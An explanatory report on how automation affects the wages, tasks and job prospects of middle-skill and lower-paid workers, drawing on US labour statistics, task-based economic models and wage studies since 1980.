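# Automation and lower-paid workers: effects on wages, tasks and bargaining power, and who receives the productivity gains

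## Which workers and technologies are meant, and where a productivity gain can go

Automation is the use of machines or software to do work that people did before. A firm that automates, or that gives its staff faster tools, can produce the same output with fewer hours of work. The saving can go to customers, the firm's owners, its workers or the company that sold the technology. The split matters to people on middling and low wages because they own few shares and live mostly on hourly pay. Economists have studied this split using wage records, company accounts, workplace experiments and the trip logs of ride-hailing apps. Most of their evidence comes from the United States and Europe.

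### Jobs and tasks

Much of this research starts from tasks instead of jobs. *Assessing employment and labour issues implicated by using AI* (2025) defines a task as "a unit of work activity that produces output", a definition it takes from the economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor. A job is a bundle of tasks that one person does for one employer. An occupation is a family of jobs, and *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) points out that these jobs can differ in their mix of tasks.

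Call-centre work is an example of what *The Directions of Technical Change* (2026) calls task bundling, in which a job needs several tasks that nobody can trade separately outside the relationship between that worker and that firm. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' profile of the occupation, *Customer Service Representatives*, lists seven typical duties, including answering questions, taking orders and processing payments, changing customers' accounts, handling complaints, and passing hard cases to a supervisor. An employer can't easily buy complaint-handling from one person and note-taking from another during the same phone call.

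Technology changes jobs one task at a time. Software may take over note-taking but leave a worker to handle complaints, so the job title stays the same while the work changes. *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (2026) argues that analyses of the spread of computers miss such changes if they only count jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) similarly says that a new technology can change the mix of tasks in an occupation without changing how many people employers want in it.

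How much a job changes depends on how many hours the affected task took, but official task lists describe what workers do without recording how long they spend on it. According to *Estimating time spent on work tasks*, many researchers would prefer to weight tasks by time but instead use substitutes, such as whether a task is "core" to the occupation. Any score of how "exposed" an occupation is to a technology therefore has the same weakness.

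### The two groups of workers

A middle-skill job is near the middle of the pay range and needs some training but usually no university degree, such as clerical work or running a machine. A lower-paid service job is near the bottom of the range and involves serving or caring for people or moving goods, such as cleaning, cooking, shop work, warehouse work and most delivery work. Economists separate the two because the numbers of these jobs have moved in opposite directions. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* summarises a 2013 study by Autor and his fellow economist David Dorn, which examined the growth of low-skill service work in the United States alongside the decline of routine middle-skill employment. "Routine" work follows rules explicit enough for a programmer to write down.

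The figures below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), which samples about 1.1 million US workplaces. The median hourly wage for all occupations was $24.51.

| Occupation | Employees, May 2025 | Median hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| *Middle-skill* | | |
| Call-centre and other customer service agents | 2,595,750 | $21.53 |
| General office clerks | 2,464,940 | $21.64 |
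| Secretaries (except legal, medical and executive) | 1,706,790 | $22.86 |
| Miscellaneous assemblers and fabricators | 1,405,030 | $21.47 |
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1,373,680 | $24.36 |
| Operators of metal and plastic cutting and pressing machines | 171,200 | $22.27 |
| *Lower-paid service* | | |
| Home health and personal care aides | 4,305,810 | $17.21 |
| Shop salespeople | 3,897,860 | $17.03 |
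| Fast food and counter workers | 3,854,050 | $15.00 |
| Cashiers | 3,089,410 | $15.81 |
| Stockers and order fillers | 2,833,810 | $17.95 |
| Waiters and waitresses | 2,270,910 | $16.94 |
| Janitors and cleaners | 2,209,760 | $17.71 |
| Restaurant cooks | 1,409,890 | $17.98 |

The eight service occupations in the table employ about 24 million people, roughly 15% of all US employees. The pay figures include tips but not overtime. The survey leaves out the self-employed, so it counts only 41,050 taxi drivers and misses most ride-hailing drivers, who usually work as independent contractors.

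The groups overlap. "Middle-skill" describes a job's place in the pay range better than its level of skill. Call-centre agents typically start with a high-school diploma and two to four weeks of training, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Home Health and Personal Care Aides* also lists a high-school diploma and short on-the-job training as the usual entry route for care work. Pay overlaps too. Agents at business support firms, which include outsourced call centres, earn a median of $17.68, about the same as a janitor, while drivers of light delivery trucks earn $21.57, slightly more than the typical agent.

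Projected job changes differ widely among lower-paid workers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupations with the largest job declines* lists cashiers first, with a projected loss of 200,600 jobs between 2025 and 2035, followed by general office clerks (156,200) and customer service agents (141,800). But the Bureau projected 739,800 additional jobs between 2024 and 2034 for care aides, who earn little more than cashiers. These projections assume that technology advances at its historical pace. The Bureau warns that its method is unlikely to give reasonable results if progress becomes much faster, so the numbers are a baseline, not a forecast of AI's effects.

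### Three kinds of technology

Economists often reserve the word automation for machines and programs that take over a task completely. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes this as existing tasks moving from workers to capital, and gives the example of an AI system that handles customer enquiries human agents used to answer. Robots that pick goods in a warehouse also fit this definition, as does the much older software that runs a payroll by fixed rules. Self-service is a mixed case, because a customer who changes an address through an app does part of the agent's work, unpaid, and the software does the rest.

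Other tools help with a task that the worker still does. An assistant program, for example, might suggest replies while the agent talks to the customer. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) rates 18,797 standard work tasks country by country for how far technology could take them over, and it does not count tasks that technology merely assists as exposed. This distinction is hard to draw because it depends on how finely one divides the work. A program that drafts a reply automates the drafting but only assists with the complaint as a whole. Assistance can also reduce the number of jobs, since an agent who works faster needs fewer hours to handle the same number of calls.

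Algorithmic management takes over the manager's tasks rather than the worker's. The OECD, an organisation of mostly high-income countries, defines it in *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) as the use of software, with or without AI, to fully or partly automate tasks that human managers traditionally carry out. Its survey covered 15 uses, of which four instruct workers (setting schedules, for instance), seven monitor them (work speed, location, the tone of calls) and four evaluate them (setting targets, rewarding or punishing performance). The worker's tasks may stay the same while the pace, the hours and sometimes the pay change.

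Such software is common. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* draws on answers from more than 6,000 mid-level managers. In the United States, 90% said that their firm used at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. The OECD attributes the high totals to the very broad definition, which includes programs that only record working time. Tools that evaluate workers were much rarer in the four European countries, at 35%.

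A single call-centre system can answer simple queries itself, prompt agents on difficult ones and score every call for the supervisor. These functions can push pay in different directions, so a study of such a system has to specify which of them it measured.

### Where the gain goes

Take an agent who earns $20 an hour and resolves 2 issues in that hour. Labour costs $10 an issue. The employer then buys an assistant program, and the agent now resolves 2.3 issues an hour. Productivity, meaning output per hour of work, has risen 15%, and the labour cost of an issue has fallen to $20 ÷ 2.3, or about $8.70. The program's supplier charges $0.30 an issue. So the amount left to divide is

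$10.00 − $8.70 − $0.30 = $1.00 an issue.

The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple, though researchers have run trials of such assistants with real agents. The dollar has four possible destinations:

| Who gets the whole dollar | Price of an issue | Owners' profit on an issue | Agent's hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | $1.00 lower | unchanged | $20.00 |
| Owners | unchanged | $1.00 higher | $20.00 |
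| Agent | unchanged | unchanged | $22.30 |
| Supplier, by raising its fee to $1.30 | unchanged | unchanged | $20.00 |

If the owners keep the dollar, they make an extra $2.30 for every hour the agent works, or nearly $4,800 over a full-time year. If the agent gets it, the $2.30 is a raise of 11.5%. The raise is smaller than the 15% rise in productivity because the supplier's original $0.30 is deducted first. The supplier has to pay for its own computers and staff out of that fee, so not all of it is profit.

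Real cases usually mix these outcomes. Pass-through is the fraction of a cost saving that reaches customers as a lower price, and rent sharing is the fraction of a firm's additional surplus that reaches its workers. The split depends mostly on who has alternatives. If rival call centres buy the same program, they will tend to undercut one another until customers receive most of the dollar. If agents are hard to replace, or have a union, they can hold out for a share. A supplier with no competitors can push its fee towards $1.30, the point at which the employer would do as well without the program. Owners keep the rest, and measuring their share requires data on prices, profits and pay together.

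The "customer" of an outsourced call centre is another company, such as a phone operator, not the person with the billing problem. If the call centre lowers its price, the phone operator may keep the saving as profit.

The table does not show the number of hours worked. Suppose the centre has 100 agents, each working 40 hours a week, who handle 8,000 issues a week. Before the program this took 4,000 hours; afterwards it takes about 3,480, or 13% less. The centre could handle the same issues with 87 agents. To keep all 100 busy, it would need 9,200 issues a week. Cheaper service might attract some of the extra issues (a firm might reopen a phone line it had closed to save money), but the number of billing problems customers have depends little on what the helpline costs to run.

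Even if the agents get the whole dollar, they can lose as a group. At $22.30 an hour, they earn about $77,600 for 3,480 hours of work, down from $80,000 for the same 8,000 issues before. The $2,400 difference is the supplier's fee. The agents who stay earn more per hour, but those whose hours disappear earn nothing there. A study that looks only at the hourly pay of people still in the job would find a gain.

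The loss may fall on applicants the centre never hires, rather than on anyone who worked there. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 289,500 openings a year for customer service agents over the coming decade, or about one for every nine jobs, all to replace people who leave the occupation. At that rate, an employer can go from 100 agents to 87 in little more than a year without dismissing anybody.

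### Gaining as a consumer, losing as an earner

Workers also benefit from lower prices as consumers, but that gain is much smaller than the loss to a worker whose job is automated. Suppose customers receive the full dollar saved on each call, and an agent who loses a $20-an-hour job finds work as a shop salesperson at the median wage of $17.03. Over a full-time year of 2,080 hours, the agent's pay falls by almost $6,200. Saving a dollar per call, the former agent would need to make about 6,200 calls a year to offset that loss.

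Every other caller is a little better off and has lost nothing. A care aide whose job has not been automated gains each time automation makes groceries or phone service cheaper. The former agent also gains from those price cuts, and enough of them across enough industries could in principle make up for the lower wage. Whether they do depends on how far prices fall, what low-wage households buy, and how much the next job pays. Workers can therefore gain on average while those whose job was automated are clearly worse off.

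Researchers often estimate such effects with difference-in-differences. They take the change in pay at, for example, firms that automated, and subtract the change over the same years at similar firms that did not. The result isolates the technology's effect only if pay in both groups would have changed by the same amount without it. It also leaves out any effect that both groups shared equally, such as an economy-wide fall in prices.

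## Theory: how automation can raise or lower a worker's pay

Economists use models to study effects that comparisons between groups of workers miss. Most recent work on automation and pay uses some form of the task model, which treats production as a long list of tasks, each done by whichever worker or machine can do it most cheaply.

### Who does each task

A firm deciding who should do a task compares the cost per unit of work, not hourly wages. A clerk who earns $20 an hour and processes 10 invoices an hour costs $2.00 per invoice, while a bookkeeper who earns $30 and processes 12 costs $2.50. The firm gives the invoices to the clerk and keeps the bookkeeper for harder work, where the bookkeeper's productivity advantage is larger.

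Now suppose a new program can process an invoice for $1.50, a task earlier software couldn't do at any price. The task moves from the clerk to the program. In the model, this shift is automation, but improving a program that already does a task is not. Faster payroll software, for example, takes no work from anyone and makes everything that depends on payroll slightly cheaper.

The clerk now needs other work. In the standard version of the model, clerks' wages adjust until employers want to hire all of them for tasks that clerks still do more cheaply than anyone or anything else. This can happen even if machines are better at everything. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), which adds firms to the task model, points out that relative cost determines who gets a task. If a machine works twice as fast as a clerk but costs three times as much per hour, the clerk gets the task. But the wage at which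 the clerk stays competitive may be low.

### The wage equation

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, turn this into an equation for the pay of a group of workers, such as women of a certain age without a degree:

w = (y/ℓ)^(1/λ) × Γ^(1/λ)

average pay = w × μ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| w | Base wage: the group's hourly pay in jobs that pay no more than its members could get elsewhere |
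| y | The economy's total output |
| ℓ | The amount of labour the group supplies |
| Γ | Task share: the range of tasks that go to the group, weighted by how productive it is at them |
| λ | How easily one task can stand in for another in production |
| μ | Average rent: the group's average pay as a multiple of its base wage |

Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that λ is below 1, which makes tasks complements. For example, an insurer can't make up for a backlog of claims with cleaner offices. They set λ at 0.5, based on research into how firms combine different kinds of workers. The exponent 1/λ is then 2, so a 1% rise in output raises the base wage by about 2%, and a 1% fall in the group's task share lowers it by about 2%.

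For a small wave of automation, and for groups that cannot do one another's tasks, the equation becomes

% change in average pay = (1/λ) × g − (1/λ) × δ − ρ × δ

Here g is the growth of output, δ is the percentage of the group's work that machines take over, and ρ is the gap in rents between the lost jobs and the group's average job. The term with g is the productivity effect. Automation lowers costs, so output grows and employers need more of every kind of labour. The middle term is the displacement effect, which affects only the group whose tasks were automated. The last term is rent dissipation, the pay that workers lose because the lost jobs paid higher rents than the ones that remain.

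### Machines that are only just good enough

In a simple example, an economy has only clerks and care workers, and each group earns half of all wages. Neither group can do the other's work, and for now no job pays a rent. Software takes over 10% of the clerks' work. In the model, average pay rises by the cost saving on the automated work, because competition passes the saving on. If the software is 30% cheaper than the clerks, the saving is 30% of 10% of half the wage bill, or 1.5% of all wages. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume the 30% figure, based on their earlier research on industrial robots. The wage equation then determines how much output must grow and what each group earns.

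| Change in | Software 30% cheaper than clerks | Software 2% cheaper than clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Output | +5.75% | +5.05% |
| Clerks' pay | −8.5% | −9.9% |
| Care workers' pay | +11.5% | +10.1% |
| Average pay | +1.5% | +0.1% |

Clerks lose in both columns because their share of tasks shrinks by 10% whether the software is excellent or barely adequate. Care workers gain because demand for care rises as the economy grows, and nobody else can supply it. Most of the effect is a transfer from clerks to care workers.

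Economists call the 2% case "so-so" automation because the machine is just good enough to replace workers at the task and saves almost nothing. If clerks could switch freely into care work, both groups would get the average raise, which is 1.5% with the better software and 0.1% with the so-so version. Real clerks can switch, but not freely. They can still gain from the better software if switching is somewhat difficult, but almost any difficulty leaves them worse off with the so-so version.

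Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "ripple effects" for the spread of wage losses from one group of workers to another. When clerks' wages fall, employers find it worthwhile to give them tasks that other people used to do, and those people bear part of the loss. Office software can therefore lower the pay of cleaners and shop workers too.

New tasks work in the opposite direction. Someone may have to handle customers who dispute the software's decisions, or check the invoices it flags. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) calls the gain from such work the reinstatement effect, and in its model new tasks for people always raise the demand for labour. New tasks add to Γ in the wage equation. If the clerks lose 10% of their work and pick up new tasks worth 4%, the net displacement is roughly 6%. If the new tasks require a programmer instead, the programmers' Γ rises and the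 clerks get only their part of the productivity effect. The model does not guarantee that new tasks appear as fast as old ones disappear, and the article attributes part of the slow growth of US employment in recent decades to a shortage of new tasks.

### When the lost job paid more than the next one

Many workers, unlike the clerks so far, earn more than another job would pay them. A union contract may set their wage, a licence may limit who can do the work, or the employer may pay more so that staff work hard and stay. The excess is called a worker rent, and it changes which machines a firm wants to buy.

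Suppose a worker earns $20.25 an hour in a job that pays 35% more than the $15 available elsewhere. The 35% is Acemoglu and Restrepo's central estimate of this premium, or rent, in jobs that US workers lost to automation between 1980 and 2016. If a machine can do the same work for $18 an hour, the firm gains $2.25 an hour by buying it. The worker moves to a $15 job and loses $5.25 an hour, so the worker and firm together are $3 an hour worse off.

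The $3 is a real loss of output. When the worker did the task, the economy gave up the $15 an hour they could have produced elsewhere. Now it uses $18 an hour in resources to build and run the machine. If rivals force the firm to cut its price, customers receive the $2.25 instead of the owners, but the $3 is still lost.

| Machine's cost per hour | What the firm does | Firm or its customers | Worker | Total |
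|---|---|---|---|---|
| $21.00 | Keeps the worker | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $18.00 | Automates | +$2.25 | −$5.25 | −$3.00 |
| $15.00 | Automates | +$5.25 | −$5.25 | $0 |
| $12.00 | Automates | +$8.25 | −$5.25 | +$3.00 |

The firm automates as soon as the machine costs less than the $20.25 wage. But automation raises total output only if the machine costs less than $15, which is 26% below the wage. A machine priced between the two raises profit and lowers total output. "You can reduce costs while reducing productivity," Acemoglu told Dizikes (2026) in *Study: Firms often use automation to control certain workers' wages*.

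Rents also affect which jobs are automated. Suppose two people do identical work, one for $15 at a small shop and the other for $20.25 under a union contract. A machine that does the work for $18 would replace only the second. Across a whole group, automation therefore tends to replace the better-paid workers first, even if the technology could do all their jobs equally well. Wages within the group then become more similar. Workers already on the base wage lose only what the whole group loses, while those paid somewhat above it lose more. Some of the group's best-paid jobs survive because no machine can do them. Researchers can look for this pattern in wage records.

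If the automated jobs in the clerks' example included rents and paid 35% more than the average clerk's job, the clerks' pay falls by about 11.5% with the better software, instead of 8.5%, and average pay across both groups rises by only 0.3%. With the so-so software, average pay falls by 1.6%. Ripple effects don't reduce the loss of rents, because losing a premium above the base wage doesn't make clerks cheaper to hire for other tasks, as a lower base wage would. The clerks therefore bear that loss alone.

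Night shifts and work on dangerous machines may pay more because few people would do them otherwise, and that extra pay isn't a rent. A worker who loses such a job to automation and moves to an easier, lower-paid one is worse off by much less than the pay gap suggests, and Acemoglu and Restrepo treat automating the job as efficient. To estimate rents, they therefore have to separate them from this compensation, which is difficult with wage data alone.

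In principle, the worker could offer to stay for $17. The firm would save $3.25 an hour, a dollar more than with the machine, and the worker would lose $3.25 instead of $5.25. Both would prefer this to automation, and if firms and workers always struck such deals, wasteful automation wouldn't happen. Acemoglu and Restrepo accept that point for models in which the two sides bargain over pay and jobs together. Their model treats rents as fixed, though the argument needs only that rents don't adjust fully. They often wouldn't, because one clerk can't reopen a national contract, and an employer that pays extra to keep staff motivated would lose that benefit by cutting pay. Even when a deal does happen, the threat of automation has cut the worker's pay by $3.25 an hour, although the firm never bought the machine.

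Rents matter less for people who already earn the least, but their employers may still automate too much because of monopsony power, meaning that workers can't easily leave and the employer can hold wages down. Suppose a warehouse has ten packers on $15 an hour and must offer $15.50 to attract an eleventh. If it pays everyone the same, hiring the extra packer costs $20.50 an hour, made up of $15.50 for the new packer and a 50-cent raise for each of the other ten. A machine that does the same work for $18 an hour is then cheaper for the warehouse than hiring, although a person would have done the work for $15.50. Acemoglu and Restrepo note that monopsony has this effect but leave a full analysis to future research.

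### Why machines may take the middle first

Rents explain which jobs within a group are attractive to automate, but not why clerical and factory work was automated before cleaning or cooking. A common explanation starts from the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell." Cleaners, cooks and managers rely on dexterity or judgement that they could not put into written rules. The work of clerks and machine operators is mostly routine, so it is easier to write down as rules for a machine.

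Acemoglu and Loebbing (2026), in *Automation and Polarization*, add a simpler reason: the people at the bottom are already cheap. They line up all workers by skill and all tasks by complexity, with more skilled workers relatively better at more complex tasks. Machines can take any stretch of the line. A machine will leave the simplest task alone if

(lowest wage ÷ the least skilled worker's output) < (machine's cost ÷ machine's output)

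This is the cost-per-unit comparison again, applied to the bottom of the range. It can hold because the machine is bad at the task, as in the Polanyi explanation, or because the wage is low. Some invented figures for the cost of an hour's worth of work show the second case:

| Task | Worker | Machine | Machine after its price falls by a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning hotel rooms | $13 | $16 | $12.00 |
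| Processing invoices | $22 | $14 | $10.50 |
| Negotiating supply contracts | $45 | $100 | $75.00 |

A machine may be able to clean a room about as cheaply as it can process invoices, but at first it saves money only on the invoices, because cleaners are paid less than the people who process them. Acemoglu and Loebbing prove that automation always begins with tasks of middling difficulty when the least skilled workers have a comparative advantage in the simplest tasks and the most skilled in the hardest. As machines get slightly cheaper, automation spreads to both simpler and harder tasks, and workers move towards the simplest and hardest ones. Workers whose skills are closest to the automated tasks do worst, while those with skills further away, whether lower or higher, do better. This pattern is called job polarisation. In the model, low wages are part of what protects the jobs of cleaners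 and cooks.

The protection ends when machines also become cheaper than people at low-paid work. In the last column of the table, the machine cleans rooms for $12, a dollar less than a person. Once machines have taken over all tasks below a certain level of complexity, further automation hurts the lowest-skilled workers most, and pay gaps widen across the whole range. Acemoglu and Loebbing fitted the model to US wages and then simulated a further 79% fall in the cost of machines, equal to the fall between 1980 and 2016. Inequality rose more than it had after the first fall, because the second led to automation further down the pay scale.

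The two economists also simulated AI as machines that become better at tasks not yet automated but stay much the same at tasks they already do. The result depends on this assumption. Low-skilled workers did worse than in the simulation with cheaper machines, and high-skilled workers did better, although the economy as a whole gained the same amount.

A minimum wage can also end the protection from automation. If the law sets a floor of $17, the cleaner costs more than the $16 machine, so the hotel has a reason to buy one. In the fitted model, raising the minimum from $10.35, the average across US states in 2022, to Washington, DC's $16.10 raised pay at the bottom by up to 10%. It also caused simple tasks to be automated and cut total employment by about 10%, with all of the losses at the bottom. Pay at the top fell by up to 5% as output shrank. The model assumes that employers compete for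 every worker. Where employers have monopsony power, a moderate floor can raise pay without that loss of jobs, and studies of actual wage floors are a better guide than the simulation.

A shortage of low-paid workers encourages automation, much as a minimum wage does. Acemoglu and Loebbing cite research on the end of the Bracero programme, which had brought Mexican farmworkers to the United States. Growers lost about half a million low-paid workers and replaced them partly with machines. In the model, a smaller supply of low-skilled workers still raises those workers' pay overall, because the automation it encourages offsets only part of the gain.

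### Whether customers buy more

An employer that automates may also end up hiring. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, reduces the question to one number, the price elasticity of demand: the percentage by which sales grow when the price falls by 1%. In a competitive market, if output per worker rises by 10%, the price falls by about 10%. With an elasticity of 1.5, customers buy about 15% more and the industry needs about 5% more workers. With an elasticity of 0.5, they buy 5% more and it needs 5% fewer. As a formula,

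% change in jobs = (elasticity − 1) × % change in output per worker

Bessen studies the American textile, steel and car industries, which each added jobs for decades while productivity grew rapidly, then later shed them. In the nineteenth century, output per hour in cotton weaving and spinning rose nearly thirtyfold, but Americans bought a hundred times as much cotton cloth, so the industry needed more than three times the labour. Demand later became saturated, and employment fell. Firms making broadwoven cloth employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, while the number in steelmaking fell from over 500,000 to 100,000. Trade caused some of the later losses, but Bessen attributes most of the decline since the 1950s to technology and changing demand.

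Bessen explains the turn by what people use a product for. People will pay a high price for a first set of clothes, but they buy curtains only once cloth is cheap. While many people still can't afford the product, each price cut brings in new buyers and new uses. Once most needs are met, further cuts have little effect on demand. Industries with large unmet demand today are therefore likely to add jobs when they automate, Bessen writes in VoxEU's *Automation and jobs when technology boosts employment*.

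The rule depends on the saving reaching the customer. The call centre in the earlier example needed to handle 15% more issues to keep all 100 agents. If it charged only its labour cost of $10 an issue and passed on the full $1 saving left after the software supplier's fee, its price would fall by 10%. Demand would then need an elasticity of 1.5, not 1, to save the jobs. If the owners kept the dollar as profit, the price would not fall and the elasticity wouldn't matter.

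Customers who spend less on the automated product have money left for other things. Acemoglu and Restrepo use a value of 0.2 for how readily people switch between the products of different industries. At that value, if the price of phone service drops by 10%, a household that used to spend $100 on it buys about 2% more and pays roughly $92. It may spend the other $8 on meals out, haircuts or care for a parent. Such services take a person's time, which is harder to automate, so more spending on them means more jobs. The economist William Baumol argued in 1967 that faster technical progress in factories than in services would shrink the factories' share of employment. David Autor and David Dorn use the same kind of reasoning to explain the growth in low-paid service work.

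Growth in service jobs does not necessarily raise service workers' pay. Former clerks and machine operators also look for these jobs, and if the supply of workers grows faster than the demand created by customers' spending, service wages fall. Office automation could therefore raise or lower a care aide's pay.

### Assumptions behind the results

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, the base wage falls until everyone has a job, so automation harms workers only through lower pay. If wages are slow to fall, some displaced clerks will be unemployed for a while and will spend less. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) builds on this loss of spending. Each firm that automates keeps the money it saves, while the lost spending of its former workers is spread across every firm that used to sell to them. With enough competing firms, each automates more than is best for them as a group. Falling wages reduce the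 incentive to automate, as in the usual model, but they do not remove the problem, because workers who keep their jobs on lower pay also spend less.

Acemoglu and Restrepo's model and Acemoglu and Loebbing's both assume that machines are available in any quantity at a constant cost and that competition removes any profit on them. All net income therefore goes to workers, which is why automation always raises average pay in Acemoglu and Loebbing's model. Acemoglu and Loebbing say that wages do worse if machines become more expensive as firms buy more of them, or if markets aren't competitive. The models explain well how workers fare relative to one another but are of little use for studying how income is split between workers and owners.

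Caselli and Manning (2019), in *Robot Arithmetic*, make a more general case for the optimistic result. They show that average wages rise if new technology makes investment goods such as machines cheaper relative to consumer goods, which the data support, and that it is unlikely every worker's wage falls. The paper's 2017 draft also requires that the technology not weaken competition between firms. Clerks could still take a large pay cut under these conditions. The result conflicts with Acemoglu and Restrepo's only over rents, meaning pay above the going rate, since automation can lower average pay when it removes enough jobs that paid such rents.

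Workers fare worse in models where capital has separate owners. In *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?* (Berg, Buffie and Zanna, 2018), only capitalists and skilled workers save, so they alone own the robots, and robots replace human labour more readily than other machines do. Automation raises growth and inequality, and in the main version of the model real wages fall in the short run.

In the long run, automation's effect on wages depends on how easily tasks substitute for one another. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models machines that improve as they gather data. If tasks are strong complements, the productivity and displacement effects eventually cancel exactly and wages stop growing. If tasks substitute easily enough, automation can stop before it reaches every task, and workers keep the remaining tasks while their wages continue to rise with productivity. The λ of 0.5 in Acemoglu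 and Restrepo's work makes tasks complements, but it comes from how firms combine broad types of workers, and the figure for the whole economy over several decades could be quite different.

Bessen argues that machines rarely replace people outright and that automation has mostly made workers more productive, which is how his model treats it. His account differs from the task model partly because the task model counts the tasks that machines take over, while he counts jobs. They also differ on the worker's value to the firm beyond any single task. *Organizing Intelligence* shows that when firms gain nothing from coordinating their staff, its results are the same as the task model's. When firms do gain, a worker who fits in well with the others can be worth keeping even though a machine does each task more cheaply.

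## Wage records since 1980 across groups, regions and occupations

American pay gaps widened in the same decades that software and industrial machinery spread through offices and factories. In the 1990s, most economists linked the two by arguing that computers raised demand for graduates and lowered it for everyone else. That does not explain why a bank clerk's job might disappear while a cleaner's survives, since neither requires a degree.

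### Routine work and the shrinking middle

In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), Autor, Levy and Murnane argued that computers replace people at manual and mental tasks that follow explicit rules, and help people whose work is solving problems or handling complicated communication. To test this, they matched workforce surveys from 1960 to 1998 with the US Labor Department's *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, in which government analysts had scored thousands of occupations on features such as finger dexterity and mathematics.

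Where computers spread, people did less routine manual and mental work and more non-routine mental work. The pattern held within industries, within occupations and among people with the same education. *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* estimates that these shifts account for 60% of the growth in relative demand for college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that came from task changes within occupations that kept the same name, which a count of jobs would have missed. The 60% estimate is less direct than the finding about tasks because it depends on a model that converts tasks into demand for graduates.

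The evidence on low-paid jobs came first from Britain. In *Lousy and Lovely Jobs*, Goos and Manning (2007) ranked British occupations by pay and followed their employment from 1975 to 1999. The best-paid and worst-paid occupations grew as a share of employment, while those in between shrank. Goos and Manning thought routine work explained this better than education did, because bar work and care work need few qualifications but are hard to write down as rules.

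Even as low-paid jobs became more common over those years, the pay gap widened between the median British worker and the worker at the tenth percentile, who earns more than only 10% of workers. Goos and Manning attributed about a third of that widening, and half of the widening between the median and the 90th percentile, to the changing mix of jobs. The rest had other causes, including growing pay differences within occupations.

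### Places with many clerks and machine operators

In the United States, low-paid service jobs did better for a while. Autor and Dorn sought to explain why in *The Growth of Low Skill Service Jobs* (2009; revised version in the *American Economic Review*, 2013). They define service occupations as jobs that involve helping or caring for others, such as preparing food, cleaning, guarding buildings, minding children and looking after the sick. Among workers with no schooling beyond high school, these jobs rose from 12.9% of all hours worked in 1980 to 19.8% in 2005. Hourly pay in them rose by about 11% after inflation over that period, or a little over 0.4% a year.

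The published version compares 722 commuting zones, which are clusters of counties where people both live and work, covering the whole mainland United States. Each occupation gets a score for how routine its work was around 1980:

routine intensity = ln(routine tasks) − ln(manual tasks) − ln(abstract tasks)

"Manual" here means work that needs physical adaptability, such as driving or waiting tables, and "abstract" means analysis and management. The score is high for a typist and low for a cleaner. The economists classify occupations as routine if they are in the top-scoring third of US employment in 1980, and a zone's routine share is the fraction of its workers in those occupations. They ask whether, in later decades, service jobs grew faster in zones with a higher routine share.

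A simple comparison could mislead, because a zone might have had unusually many clerks in 1980 due to a local boom, and the end of that boom could have pushed people into service work. The economists therefore used only the part of the routine share that they could predict from the zone's industries in 1950, before offices had computers. They combined each zone's 1950 industry mix with how routine each industry's work was in other states. For instance, a zone with many insurers in 1950 would tend to have many clerks in 1980, whatever happened to its economy in between.

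This isolates the effect of routine work only if the industries of 1950 influenced later service jobs solely through the routine work they left behind. That is a strong condition, because old factory towns also faced more foreign competition after 1980, and some lost population.

Autor and Dorn found that areas with more routine work adopted information technology faster and moved more low-skilled workers into service jobs. Earnings there grew at the top and the bottom of the pay range, and skilled workers moved in. Autor and Dorn attribute the growth in service jobs to falling computer costs combined with consumers' taste for variety.

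Service jobs also explain much of the national pattern. In a recalculation of the changes from 1980 to 2005 that held employment and pay in service jobs at their 1980 levels, most of the growth at the bottom of the occupational ranking disappeared.

Like difference-in-differences, a comparison between zones leaves out any effect that was the same in every zone. It also tracks places and occupations rather than individual workers, so it does not measure the pay cut of a machine operator who becomes a cook.

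### Following groups of similar people

Sorting people by characteristics that automation can't alter is one way to include workers who change occupation. Acemoglu and Restrepo did this in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality* (2021; published in *Econometrica* in 2022). They attributed 50% to 70% of changes in the US wage structure over four decades to the falling relative pay of groups that specialised in routine tasks in industries that automated quickly.

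Their later study, *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, which according to Dizikes appeared in the May 2026 issue of the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, uses nearly the same measure. Acemoglu and Restrepo divide American workers into 500 groups by sex, five levels of education, five age bands, five categories of race and ethnicity, and whether they were born in the country. They take each group's average hourly pay from the 1980 census and from the Census Bureau's surveys of 2015 to 2017. A group, such as US-born Hispanic women in one age band with a high-school diploma, contains different people in the two periods.

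No record lists the tasks that machines took over from each group, so the economists infer them in stages. They start with the fall in labour's share of income in each of 49 industries and keep only the part associated with three signs of automation: industrial robots, specialised software and dedicated machinery. These three explain about half of the differences between industries in that fall since 1987. The economists then divide the loss among groups according to who held routine jobs in 1980, defined as jobs in the third of occupations with the most routine content.

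The method requires two assumptions: that only routine tasks were automated between 1980 and 2016, and that within an industry every group lost its routine tasks at the same rate. A group's task displacement is then the sum, over all industries, of

(share of the group's work in the industry) × (how routine its jobs there were, relative to the industry average) × (share of the industry's tasks lost to automation)

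As an invented example, suppose automation cut labour's share of income in an industry by a fifth, from 60% to 48%. Acemoglu and Restrepo would divide this fall by 0.91, because automated tasks become cheaper and take a smaller part of spending, which makes the fall look smaller. They would also divide by 1.35, because the lost jobs paid more than average, so each lost hour removed more than an average hour's pay. The industry's task loss is then about 16%. A group that did half its work there, in jobs 1.5 times as routine as the industry's average, would lose 0.5 × 1.5 × 16%, or about 12% of its tasks, if automation didn't affect its other work.

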